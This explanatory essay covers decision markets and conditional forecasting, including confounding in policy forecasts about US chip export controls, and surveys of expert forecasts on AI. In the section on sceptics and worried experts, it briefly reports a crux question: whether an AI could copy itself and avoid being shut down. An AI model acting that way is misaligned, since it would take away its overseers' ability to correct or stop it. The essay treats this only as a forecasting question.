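Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't solve the problem as long as bets lapse when the final price is below some line. Two traders might agree that the price has a 50% chance of clearing the line, and that the coin has a 60% chance of heads if it does. If the price doesn't clear the line, the first trader expects heads 10% of the time and the second expects it 40% of the time. Overall, the first trader thinks the coin has a 35% chance of heads and the second thinks it has a 50% chance. But every bet lapses in the cases they disagree about, so any payout rule gives them the same expected winnings and they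 will bid the same amount. Nobody can tell from their bids which estimate each trader holds.

Dynomight corrected a gap in the original proof, thanking a reader, Baram Sosis. The proof had required only that the traders expect the same average outcome when the bets count. But a payout rule could also use how outcomes vary with the final price, so the traders have to agree about prices and outcomes together. The corrected proof applies only to markets that always refund bets below the line, and to traders who bid before they know the final price. Most of the proposed remedies relax one of these conditions.

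### Price, information, decision

Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both versions of the coin market. He calls the problem decision selection bias and says he discussed it in a talk in October 1999, long before these critics. He says it arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and that information then influences the decision. With coin B, the secret comes out after people have bet and before the organiser chooses. With export controls, officials act on intelligence that never reached the traders.

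So he recommends preventing that sequence. Hanson advised in 2002 that governments should announce when they will decide, let decision makers and their advisers trade, and use the prices from just before the decision. Someone who doesn't know when they will need to decide can run a new market before each possible moment, with "wait" as an option. In the second coin market, traders would then choose each day between A, B and waiting for the secret to come out.

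This works in the export control example. If officials trade on what they know until the prices reflect it, the forecasts will be 50% and 60% when the threat is high, or 10% and 20% when it is low. Either pair shows the correct 10-point benefit.

The drawback is that officials would be trading on classified intelligence, and anyone watching the prices, including the Chinese government, could tell how close US officials thought Chinese labs were. Timing is also difficult. A corporate board can vote on its chief executive at a set time, but export controls go through committees, both chambers of Congress, the president and then the officials who write and enforce the rules, and new information arrives at each stage. Separate markets for each stage would divide the few traders even further.

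In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson uses the decision to keep or dismiss a chief executive to argue that the problem is rare. He plots the company's value if the executive stays against its value if the executive goes, and supposes that the true point could lie anywhere in an oval. The board knows the exact point, while traders know only the oval. For one carefully chosen oval, the prices favour keeping the executive even though dismissal is the better choice given what the traders know. For most of the others he tried, the prices favoured the right choice.

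This is reassuring about boards, but it comes from counting shapes on a graph, and government decisions aren't spread evenly across those shapes. When officials tighten controls because of a secret warning, the cause of the policy is also a cause of the bad outcome, which is about the worst case of the problem. Hanson says theory can only partly answer the question and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

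### A statue of a bull

A critic writing in January 2026 argued that Hanson's fixes fail even when no secret information is involved, and called decision markets "parasitic" on the organisations that use them. The critic starts with a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would slightly harm national welfare because it costs more than it brings in.

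Suppose traders believe that a country is more likely to approve a wasteful statue when its economy is strong. National welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, each equally likely, and the statue lowers welfare by 2 points either way. If the country approves the statue in 70% of good times and 30% of bad times, welfare averages 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 48 = 83 after an approval and 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65 after a rejection. Traders who care only about winning bets will therefore pay more for a bet on welfare that depends on approval than for one that depends on rejection, even if they know the statue is a waste. Under futarchy, which adopts the policies that markets associate with higher welfare, the country would build it.

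The same reasoning can make a good policy look harmful. Traders may take a bank rescue package as a sign that a crisis is coming, and so forecast lower welfare if the government adopts it. An emergency programme of chip controls could look bad for the same reason.

According to this critic, the belief sustains itself by becoming true. Traders with good news about the economy buy approval tickets, which makes approval more likely in good times. Traders like this signal because they can put all their money on the side more likely to count. They profit from betting on the economy while the country pays for the statue, which is why the critic uses the word "parasitic". The effect is largest when each trader knows little, which is when a government would most want a market to combine what they know.

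The argument is weakest on how the belief starts and how strong it becomes. Traders could instead decide that only desperate countries build bulls, in which case they would forecast worse results with the statue, or they could reach no shared view at all. Hanson would add that once the price reflects the traders' information, approval reveals nothing more to someone who bets at the last minute. The critic replies that each trader still knows things that aren't reflected in the price. That seems right in general, but the critic doesn't show how large the remaining effect would be.

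There is little real-world evidence. The critic points to Ford, which in the mid-2000s let employees bet on whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that low and middling prices in these markets were much too optimistic. The critic suspects that traders assumed any feature good enough for Ford to test must have some merit. But if that inference had been sound, the features Ford tested would have done about as well as the prices implied. Instead, the ones whose prices had dropped all seem to have failed. Ford may also have cancelled some of the markets without showing the features to customers. The Ford case is therefore stronger evidence of a badly run market than of a biased one.

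### Rolling a die

Medical researchers deal with confounding by assigning treatments at random, and a government could do something similar with a policy. Dynomight describes a common proposal in which the decision maker promises, before the market opens, to roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on any number from 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision maker is free to choose the policy, including by following the market's prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin toss decides the policy.

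In the export control example, the coin toss doesn't depend on the threat, so a trader who wants to win must price parity at the causal figures, 30% with tighter controls and 40% without. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about the general case. It reports that traders don't always gain by being honest if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, but that a suitable random rule can make honesty profitable.

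Randomising suits decisions that are small and numerous. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a market on whether scientific findings will hold up when the studies are repeated. The organisers can't repeat them all, so they might give each study a 5% chance of being repeated and multiply the payoffs by 20 for those chosen. Traders then have a reason to take every study seriously, and the organisers lose little by choosing at random.

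A national policy is a single large decision, which makes it hard to randomise. Even Dynomight hopes that NATO won't randomise a no-fly zone. If the United States set a 5% chance of deciding its export policy by coin toss, there would be a 2.5% chance that it ended up with the opposite of the policy it wanted, and a 95% chance that nobody learned which traders were right. Congress couldn't credibly promise to go through with the toss, and traders who doubted the promise would go back to basing their prices on the government's motives.

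Settling bets only rarely also helps manipulators. The critic who proposed the bull example imagines two firms competing for a government contract, with bets counting 1% of the time and officials following the price in 80% of the other cases. If the worse firm can keep its price higher, it wins the contract about 79% of the time, but its bets count only 0.5% of the time. It could therefore risk nearly 160 times the contract's value on those bets and still break even. Multiplying the stakes, as in the replication market, would make manipulation riskier again, but anyone betting against the firm would also need much more money.

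In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less harmful way to randomize: randomly reject about 5% of the changes a government would otherwise make. Abandoning a good reform now and then does less harm than adopting bad ones. One of his readers asked whether the bets would then have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the export control example suggests that they would. If officials randomly cancel 5% of the tightening they had planned, the forecast for "not tightened" rises only from 28% to about 29%, because most of those cases are still ordinary low-threat ones. If bets on "not tightened" count only when a planned tightening was randomly cancelled, the forecast becomes 52%. The difference between this and the 42% forecast for plans that go ahead is exactly the 10-point benefit.

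Randomising the decision means that the decision maker must sometimes choose an option that forecasters expect to be worse. To avoid this, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on a proxy, something that people can observe whichever option the decision maker takes. The decision maker can then always choose the option that looks best. For export controls, the proxy might be a later panel's verdict on what each policy would have done, but forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinion, and interested parties would lobby the panel.

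### Holding the hidden factor still

Statisticians who can't randomise try to compare like with like. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the pseudonymous writer Anders_H, shows how this would work with an invented American election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. The world is in one of seven equally likely states. In four of them, North Korea's leader stays in power. Clinton wins two of these and Bush wins two, and each suffers a nuclear attack in one. In the other three, a rebel has overthrown the leader and there is no attack. Clinton wins one of these and Bush wins two.

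The chance of an attack is therefore 1/3 given that Clinton wins and 1/4 given that Bush wins. But the example assumes that the choice of president has no effect on the chance of an attack, so the causal figure is 2/7 for both. Traders who bet separately on the cases where the leader survives and where he doesn't would put the chance of an attack at 1/2 if he survives and 0 if he doesn't, whichever candidate wins. Weighting these by the 4/7 chance that he survives and the 3/7 chance that he doesn't gives 2/7 for each candidate.

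For export controls, a panel could forecast parity with and without controls under both a high and a low threat, then weight the forecasts by the probability of each threat level. That takes four conditional forecasts instead of two. Five yes-or-no factors would take 2 × 2⁵ = 64, most of them about situations that never arise. People would also disagree about which factors to include, and an official couldn't settle bets on a factor that stayed secret.

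Holding the wrong factor fixed makes a forecast misleading. Suppose the forecasts held fixed how much compute China has in 2028. Export controls work mainly by reducing that compute, so they would seem to do almost nothing if we compared only futures with the same amount. Dynomight's rule is to hold fixed whatever influences both the policy and the outcome, and nothing that the policy changes.

Some events are nearly random without anyone randomising them. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets count only if the vote is very close, so that the winner is nearly a matter of luck. Bets on an export control bill could similarly count only if it passed or failed by a vote or two. However, a law that barely passes may be weakly enforced, so the forecast might not apply to a popular law. Dynomight raises a similar worry about a narrow presidential result, which could cause riots that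 a clear one wouldn't.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz found a natural experiment of this kind in the 2004 election. For much of that year, share prices and Bush's chances of re-election rose and fell together, which seemed to imply that his victory would raise American shares by about 20%. But bad economic news was hurting both. On election night, leaked exit polls wrongly suggested that Kerry would win. Bush's chances fell by 25 points and shares fell by 1%, which implies an effect of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4%. When the real results came in, his chances rose by 60 points and shares by about 1.5%, which implies 2.5%. These estimates are much more believable than the 20% because the news that night was about votes and had little to do with the economy.

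Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest building this into a market by adding bets on an event that would change the chance of a decision without affecting the outcome in any other way. Suppose the retirement of a committee chair would raise the chance of tighter controls from 50% to 70%, and traders think it would lower the chance of parity from 35% to 33%. Dividing the 2-point fall by the 20-point rise gives the correct effect of −10 points. The post on the Platner race divided two price changes in the same way and relied on the same assumption. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that the method is also fragile. If the 33% is off by one point, the estimated effect becomes −5 or −15 points.

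### The same problem inside a story

Like a forecaster, a scenario's author compares worlds that differ in more than the policy, but the author chooses how they differ. In the export control example, a company that wants tighter controls could compare a low-threat world where Washington tightens them, with a 10% chance of parity, to a high-threat world where it doesn't, with a 60% chance. The controls would seem to cut the risk by 50 percentage points. A company that sells chips could compare a high-threat world with tighter controls (50%) to a low-threat world without them (20%), so that the controls would seem to add 30 points. Both comparisons use probabilities from the same accurate set.

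Anthropic's *2028* does not explain why Washington acts in one branch and not in the other. A government that closes the chip loopholes, punishes distillation and speeds up adoption all at once is probably well organised and on good terms with its allies, and might keep a longer lead even with weaker controls. In the second branch, Chinese hackers get into more American infrastructure. A distracted or divided government could cause both that and the loose controls. The paper attributes the whole difference between the branches to its policies, but some of it may be due to the kind of government that would adopt them.

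*AI 2027* handles this better at the point where its story forks. The committee sees the same evidence whichever way it votes, so the two worlds have no hidden differences at that moment, much as in Hanson's close elections. Later changes spoil the comparison, but the fork shows that a scenario's author, unlike a market, can hold the world fixed simply by saying so.

Conditional forecasts give explicit numbers, which sometimes look wrong. If a panel gave 42% with tighter controls and 28% without, most officials would ask why a chip ban should help China, and the answer would lead them to the hidden threat. If the bias ran the other way and the panel gave 18% with controls and 52% without, the policy would look highly effective, as it does in Anthropic's two branches, and an official who already favoured controls would have no reason to question the numbers.

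## What conditional forecasts about AI have shown so far

Researchers can also ask forecasters directly for a policy's effect, and tell them to ignore the politics that would lead a government to adopt it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this for six policies for the American economy, questioning 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate forecasting records, most of whom ranked in the top 2% in the intelligence community's forecasting tournament.

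### Six policies, one at a time

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all the jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it beats people at most mental and physical tasks, and can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the contract for it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance of best matching reality, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

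The respondents then forecast the economy under each description. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029 overall, and 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues warn that confounding may explain part of gaps like this one.

For the policies, they asked for the causal effect. Each respondent estimated how much one policy alone would change growth and the share of adults who work or look for work, compared with having none of the six. They told respondents to set aside the conditions, political or otherwise, under which a government might adopt the policy. In the export control example, this would be like asking for the 10-point benefit instead of the 42% and 28%. The table shows the economists' median answers for 2030.

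| Policy | Change in annual growth (percentage points) | Change in share of adults in the labour force (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for workers displaced by automation | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Longer and more generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 |
| A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 0 | −2 |
| A "Manhattan Project" for AI | +0.2 | 0 |
| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 0 | 0 |
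| A guaranteed federal job for anyone who wants one | 0 | +1 |

The AI Manhattan Project would spend 0.4% of GDP a year, about $120 billion, on AI research and infrastructure. A 0.7% sales tax would pay for it. An extra 0.2 points of growth a year would leave the economy about 1% bigger after five years.

Nobody will ever be able to check the numbers in this table against what happens, because if Congress launches the project, nobody will see how the economy would have grown without it. The forecast effect is also too small to notice. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts, the middle 80% of the distribution for growth ran from 0.7% to 4.6%, a range about 19 times as wide as the project's forecast effect.

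There is better evidence on the effects of smaller policies. Karger and colleagues cite research on Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The research compared people just on either side of a cut-off and found that the help shortened unemployment by nearly four months and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. Estimates for the retraining policy can draw on evidence like this, but a national project to speed up AI has no cut-off that would allow the same comparison.

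Some of the survey's other forecasts can be checked soon. The median economist gave a 15% chance that the US would adopt something like the Manhattan Project by the end of 2026, and less than 1% for the basic income and the job guarantee. A panel of economists will decide whether any policy adopted is similar enough to count. The growth forecasts can't be checked until 2030. Respondents have little to gain from being right, because the organisers paid them by the hour and awarded prizes for the most insightful explanations.

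The sample is also less distinguished than the survey's summary suggests. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit research group behind the survey, calls the 69 economists "leading". Only two of them came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names, and 37% had published in one of the top five journals. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 147 finished the survey.

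Even careful respondents found it hard to keep their conditional forecasts consistent with their overall ones. Someone who thinks rapid AI progress is fairly likely, and expects it to transform the economy, should give a wide overall range for growth. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists gave overall ranges too narrow to fit their own conditional answers.

The survey's most useful finding for policy may be that economists' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of the contest with China, agreeing on a forecast of who will have the better model in 2028 would leave most of the argument unsettled, because people would still disagree about how much a lead matters.

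### Finding questions that would change someone's mind

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the questions most useful for forecasting whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would change it a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Events could depend on earlier ones, so the questions branched like a tree.

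The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely defined questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of the population for more than a year or stop 5% of adults from voting in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it happened and if it didn't.

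A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the forecast by a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance. The answer to one question is equally likely to raise this to 15% or lower it to 5%. The answer to another has a 1% chance of raising it to 30% and otherwise hardly changes it. At 10%, her expected Brier score is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Learning the first answer would reduce this to 0.175 on average, and learning the second would reduce it to about 0.1792. The first question is therefore about six times as informative, although the second could change her forecast by much more.

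Knowing for certain whether extinction would happen would cut her expected score to zero, so the first question provides about 3% of the most that any information could. McCaslin and colleagues also report each question's value as a percentage of this maximum. The best new question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and an ineffective response to it, reached 6.3%. The best of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms reached 0.28%. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

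A popular platform question about compute restrictions scored only 0.13%. The scores measure only how much a question matters for extinction, so this result is little evidence about whether chip controls would preserve an American lead. The same question could be very informative about the gap between American and Chinese models in 2028, and a tree built around that gap would probably contain different questions altogether.

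The method has serious limits. Eight people supplied the scores, they answered quickly, and most of the events had tiny probabilities. They also had to predict how their own views would change. Someone who says they would worry if AI started hacking on its own may find reasons not to when it happens. The researchers want to check in 2030 whether people's views change as they predicted.

Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes an earlier pilot by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. The center wrote three scenarios about the AI industry and technological tension between the US and China, then paired them with crowd forecasts for the next five years. Those five years have passed, so anyone with the forecasts can now check them against what happened.

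### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were all specialists recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that would threaten humanity's existence, and the median worried participant gave 25%.

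The sceptics and worried participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median forecast had only moved to 0.12% and the worried group's to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason for the change.

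Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their views. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress produced no such finding. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of nearly 23 points between the groups by only about 1.2 points.

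The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The questions most likely to change the worried experts' views were about whether researchers could make AI systems safe, while the sceptics' were about deadly technologies and AIs that tried to gain power. Research that answered one group's questions would often do little to change the other's views. Evidence about near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, would do little to change either group's views.

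The two groups agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But they disagreed about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

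A commenter on the institute's post took the result as evidence against the worried side. He argued that they have a strong motive to believe their own argument, because if it is right they are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake. He may be right about the motives, but superforecasters start from how often things have happened before, which works well until something new happens. A test on past geopolitical events doesn't show how well they would forecast something new.

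### A panel's odds on mathematics

A 2026 result on AI provides a direct test of this. Since June 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts for forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) lists 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public.

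In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and only one had been solved. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

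On 8 September 2026, about a year later, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

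The panel may still score well because of how the question defines "solved". In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute must accept the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. For the one earlier winner, acceptance took seven years. Five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

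No proof from 2026 can meet these terms by the end of 2027, so the median expert's 10% forecast for that date will get an excellent Brier score of 0.02. The 20% forecast for 2030 will score 1.28 if the Clay institute accepts a proof in time, and 0.08 if acceptance takes as long as it did before. A forecast about AI could therefore look very good or very bad depending on how quickly the institute accepts a proof.

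The rule explains much of the experts' caution about 2027 and some of it about 2030, but not the 40% chance they gave to failure by 2040. A straight line between their figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches even odds around the middle of 2038. If approval takes two to seven years, their midpoint for the proof itself falls between 2031 and 2036, five to ten years after AI produced it.

Other forecasters gave higher odds, though none thought it likely by 2030. In mid-2025, the Manifold market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%, with 173 traders. In late 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 38% chance that AI would be the one to solve the next problem (isinlor, 2020, *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*). Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and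 a journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030 and a median date of December 2035.

Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's figure, and 80% for 2040. A claim by an interested party influenced him most. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company and some mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and might need a year to a year and a half. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, a job he compared to being "a bullshit filter". Twenty months after Hassabis spoke, a different company solved the problem that press reports had linked to DeepMind.

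People who gave low odds mostly ignored Hassabis or dismissed his claim as corporate talk. One expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The president knew the problems well and had no AI model to sell, but Hassabis knew what his researchers were working on. It is sensible to discount a company's claim, but people who gave this one no weight ignored the best evidence available.

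### Votes mistaken for odds

*Introducing LEAP*, the November 2025 post presenting the panel's first results, originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. This was wrong because the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would, in December 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the closest to reality.

The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario is different from the probability that the scenario will be the panel's most popular choice. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert who is sure that most of the panel will choose the moderate scenario might still expect 23% of its members to choose the rapid one, so the 23% can't be converted into a probability.

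Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were able to spot the problem within days because the report included the full question, and the institute corrected the report and the post. Anyone who quoted the first version in a debate about AI timelines would have cited a number that no expert gave, though the mistake had nothing to do with money or policy.

Karger and colleagues asked for actual probabilities in the economic survey, but they also let a panel judge which scenario was closest. The economists' 14% is therefore the chance that the panel would choose the rapid scenario, which could happen even if AI didn't do everything in its description. A world where AI outperforms every programmer but robots still struggle with dishes might count as rapid or moderate, depending on the judges. A growth forecast "given rapid progress" has to cover every world the judges might classify as rapid.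 The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shares some of this limitation. It reports the panel's answers about disasters under different AI scenarios and says they only partly identify the risk that rapid progress adds.

### Mostly too slow

The panel's forecasts of AI's abilities are already becoming outdated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), members again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

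The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to finish 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The increase from 1.5 to 3.1 hours was 84% of what the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

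The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites a 2025 paper which found that, in older forecasts too, both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares results with the median forecasts of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals recruited through a newsletter and social media. They overestimated the SWE-bench coding score, but most of their other forecasts about AI's abilities were accurate or too low.

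| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

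The revenue question gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure, which explains only part of their error. With the right figure, even the faster growth that many of them assumed would have produced a forecast of about $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold that year.

Forecasters did less well on questions about danger. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.52, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the worst miss is worrying because forecasters had doubted either that models would give amateurs meaningful help in making such weapons or that a company would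 admit it.

### Disinterest and accuracy

In the last few years, forecasters with nothing to sell have not been accurate about AI. They have tended to underestimate how fast it would progress, whereas *AI 2027* mostly overestimated it. Elon Musk's suggestion that AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025 was even further off. Actual progress has mostly fallen between the predictions of people who warn or boast about AI and those of professional forecasters.

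A person's interests may also matter less than the setting in which they speak. The LEAP panel includes 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of whom work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. When the institute compared industry staff, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. On a survey with precise questions, people from the industry gave much the same answers as the other groups. Industry leaders have made far bolder claims in public. Amodei, for example, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected 5% in 2030, and 6% even if AI progressed rapidly.

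Those staff may differ from their bosses because they have less at stake, because they know less, or because exact questions encourage caution. An official who wants to know what an AI company really expects could learn more from a survey of 20 of its researchers than from its policy paper. But the panel's experience with mathematics suggests that cautious answers aren't necessarily well informed. The official should also ask about specific projects, where an insider such as Hassabis knows things that survey respondents don't.

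The forecasters aren't entirely disinterested either. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the economic survey, the conditional trees and the adversarial collaboration, and it also pays for a lot of work on AI risk. But the money probably didn't bias the forecasts towards alarm, because the institute published a median probability of 0.12% for catastrophe and many forecasts that underestimated AI progress.

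The outsiders' record also doesn't show which way they would err on the claims in *2028*. If they underestimate American and Chinese labs by the same amount, their forecast of the gap between the two could still be right. They would be more likely to misjudge how much the gap matters. Someone who expects AI in 2028 to be only modestly better than today's will think a 12-month lead matters little, and so will see little value in a policy that secures one.

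## Turning a race scenario into questions that can be scored

Forecasters could agree on how far ahead American models will be in 2028 and still disagree about how much the lead matters. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) treats this as a general weakness of forecasts. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a naval clash with China will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year. But officials want to know how far China will threaten American interests over decades, and nobody can define "threaten" or "interests" precisely enough to score the answer. Scenarios have the opposite weakness of being too broad. In 2020 RAND described four possible Chinas in 2050, triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding, which cover so much ground that they give an official little reason to choose one strategy over another.

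Tetlock and Scoblic, a forecasting specialist, want planners to write the scenarios first, then a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would show which scenario is on its way. Every question has to pass the clairvoyance test: someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. That rules out "Will China win the AI race?" but allows "Will a Chinese model top this ranking on 31 December 2028?" The questions need short deadlines because, they say, even the best forecasters do little better than chance three to five years ahead.

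The questions should also be varied, because people are bad at spotting which events matter. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats often misjudged how important current events would turn out to be. Axios' *A new science of prediction* adds that journalists ignored the 2012 paper on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which won its discoverers a Nobel Prize eight years later.

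Two of the sample questions for the triumphant China scenario now have answers. China did not take control of Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, by the end of 2020, and its economy did not grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither answer helped much in judging whether the scenario was coming true, because a "yes" was never likely. Suppose a reader gave the scenario a 10% chance, and thought such fast growth had a 5% chance in that scenario and a 1% chance otherwise. The "no" would lower the reader's estimate for the scenario only to about 9.6%. A good cluster needs questions for which both "yes" and "no" are realistic answers.

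### Five steps from story to score

RAND and Metaculus have since turned the idea into a method called integrated strategic forecasting. Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND described the method with Molly Hickman of Metaculus. It has five steps, illustrated here with the contest between the US and China.

1. **Scoping.** Project managers and officials agree on the topic, the aims, the time limit and who has a stake. The topic might be how far Chinese AI will trail in 2028 and what Washington can do about it.
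2. **Breaking scenarios down.** Subject experts write the scenarios and split them into drivers, sub-drivers and signals. China's supply of compute is a driver, chips rented abroad are a sub-driver, and a new licensing rule is a signal. The team then turns the signals into questions with checkable answers and keeps the ones with the highest value of information.
3. **Mapping.** The team arranges the questions on a map that ties each one to its signal and driver, and decides which to ask first.
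4. **Feeding forecasts back.** Forecasters give probabilities and reasons, which the team uses to revise the scenarios. If an answer surprises them or contradicts a key assumption, they go back over the breakdown.
5. **Briefing and repeating.** The team tells officials how the scenarios and forecasts have changed, at a time that suits the planning cycle, and begins again.

A question has a high value of information when its answer is uncertain and important. McCaslin and colleagues also used this measure for their questions about extinction. Suppose an official gives a 30% chance to an American lead of 12 months or more at the end of 2028. Her expected Brier score is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. She considers asking whether the lead will reach eight months by the end of 2027, which she thinks is 25% likely. A "yes" would raise her 30% to 72% and a "no" would lower it to 16%, so learning the answer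 would cut her expected score to about 0.30.

RAND and Metaculus call the method exploratory, and the evidence for it is indirect. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes an earlier version that grew partly out of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's pilot, and it credits Scoblic and Tetlock with the idea. The initiative attracted 3,433 forecasters, who made 200,901 forecasts, and it scored 298 of its 409 questions before it closed. Its archive shows who forecast well, but not whether officials who saw the breakdowns chose better policies than officials who saw only scenarios or only forecasts.

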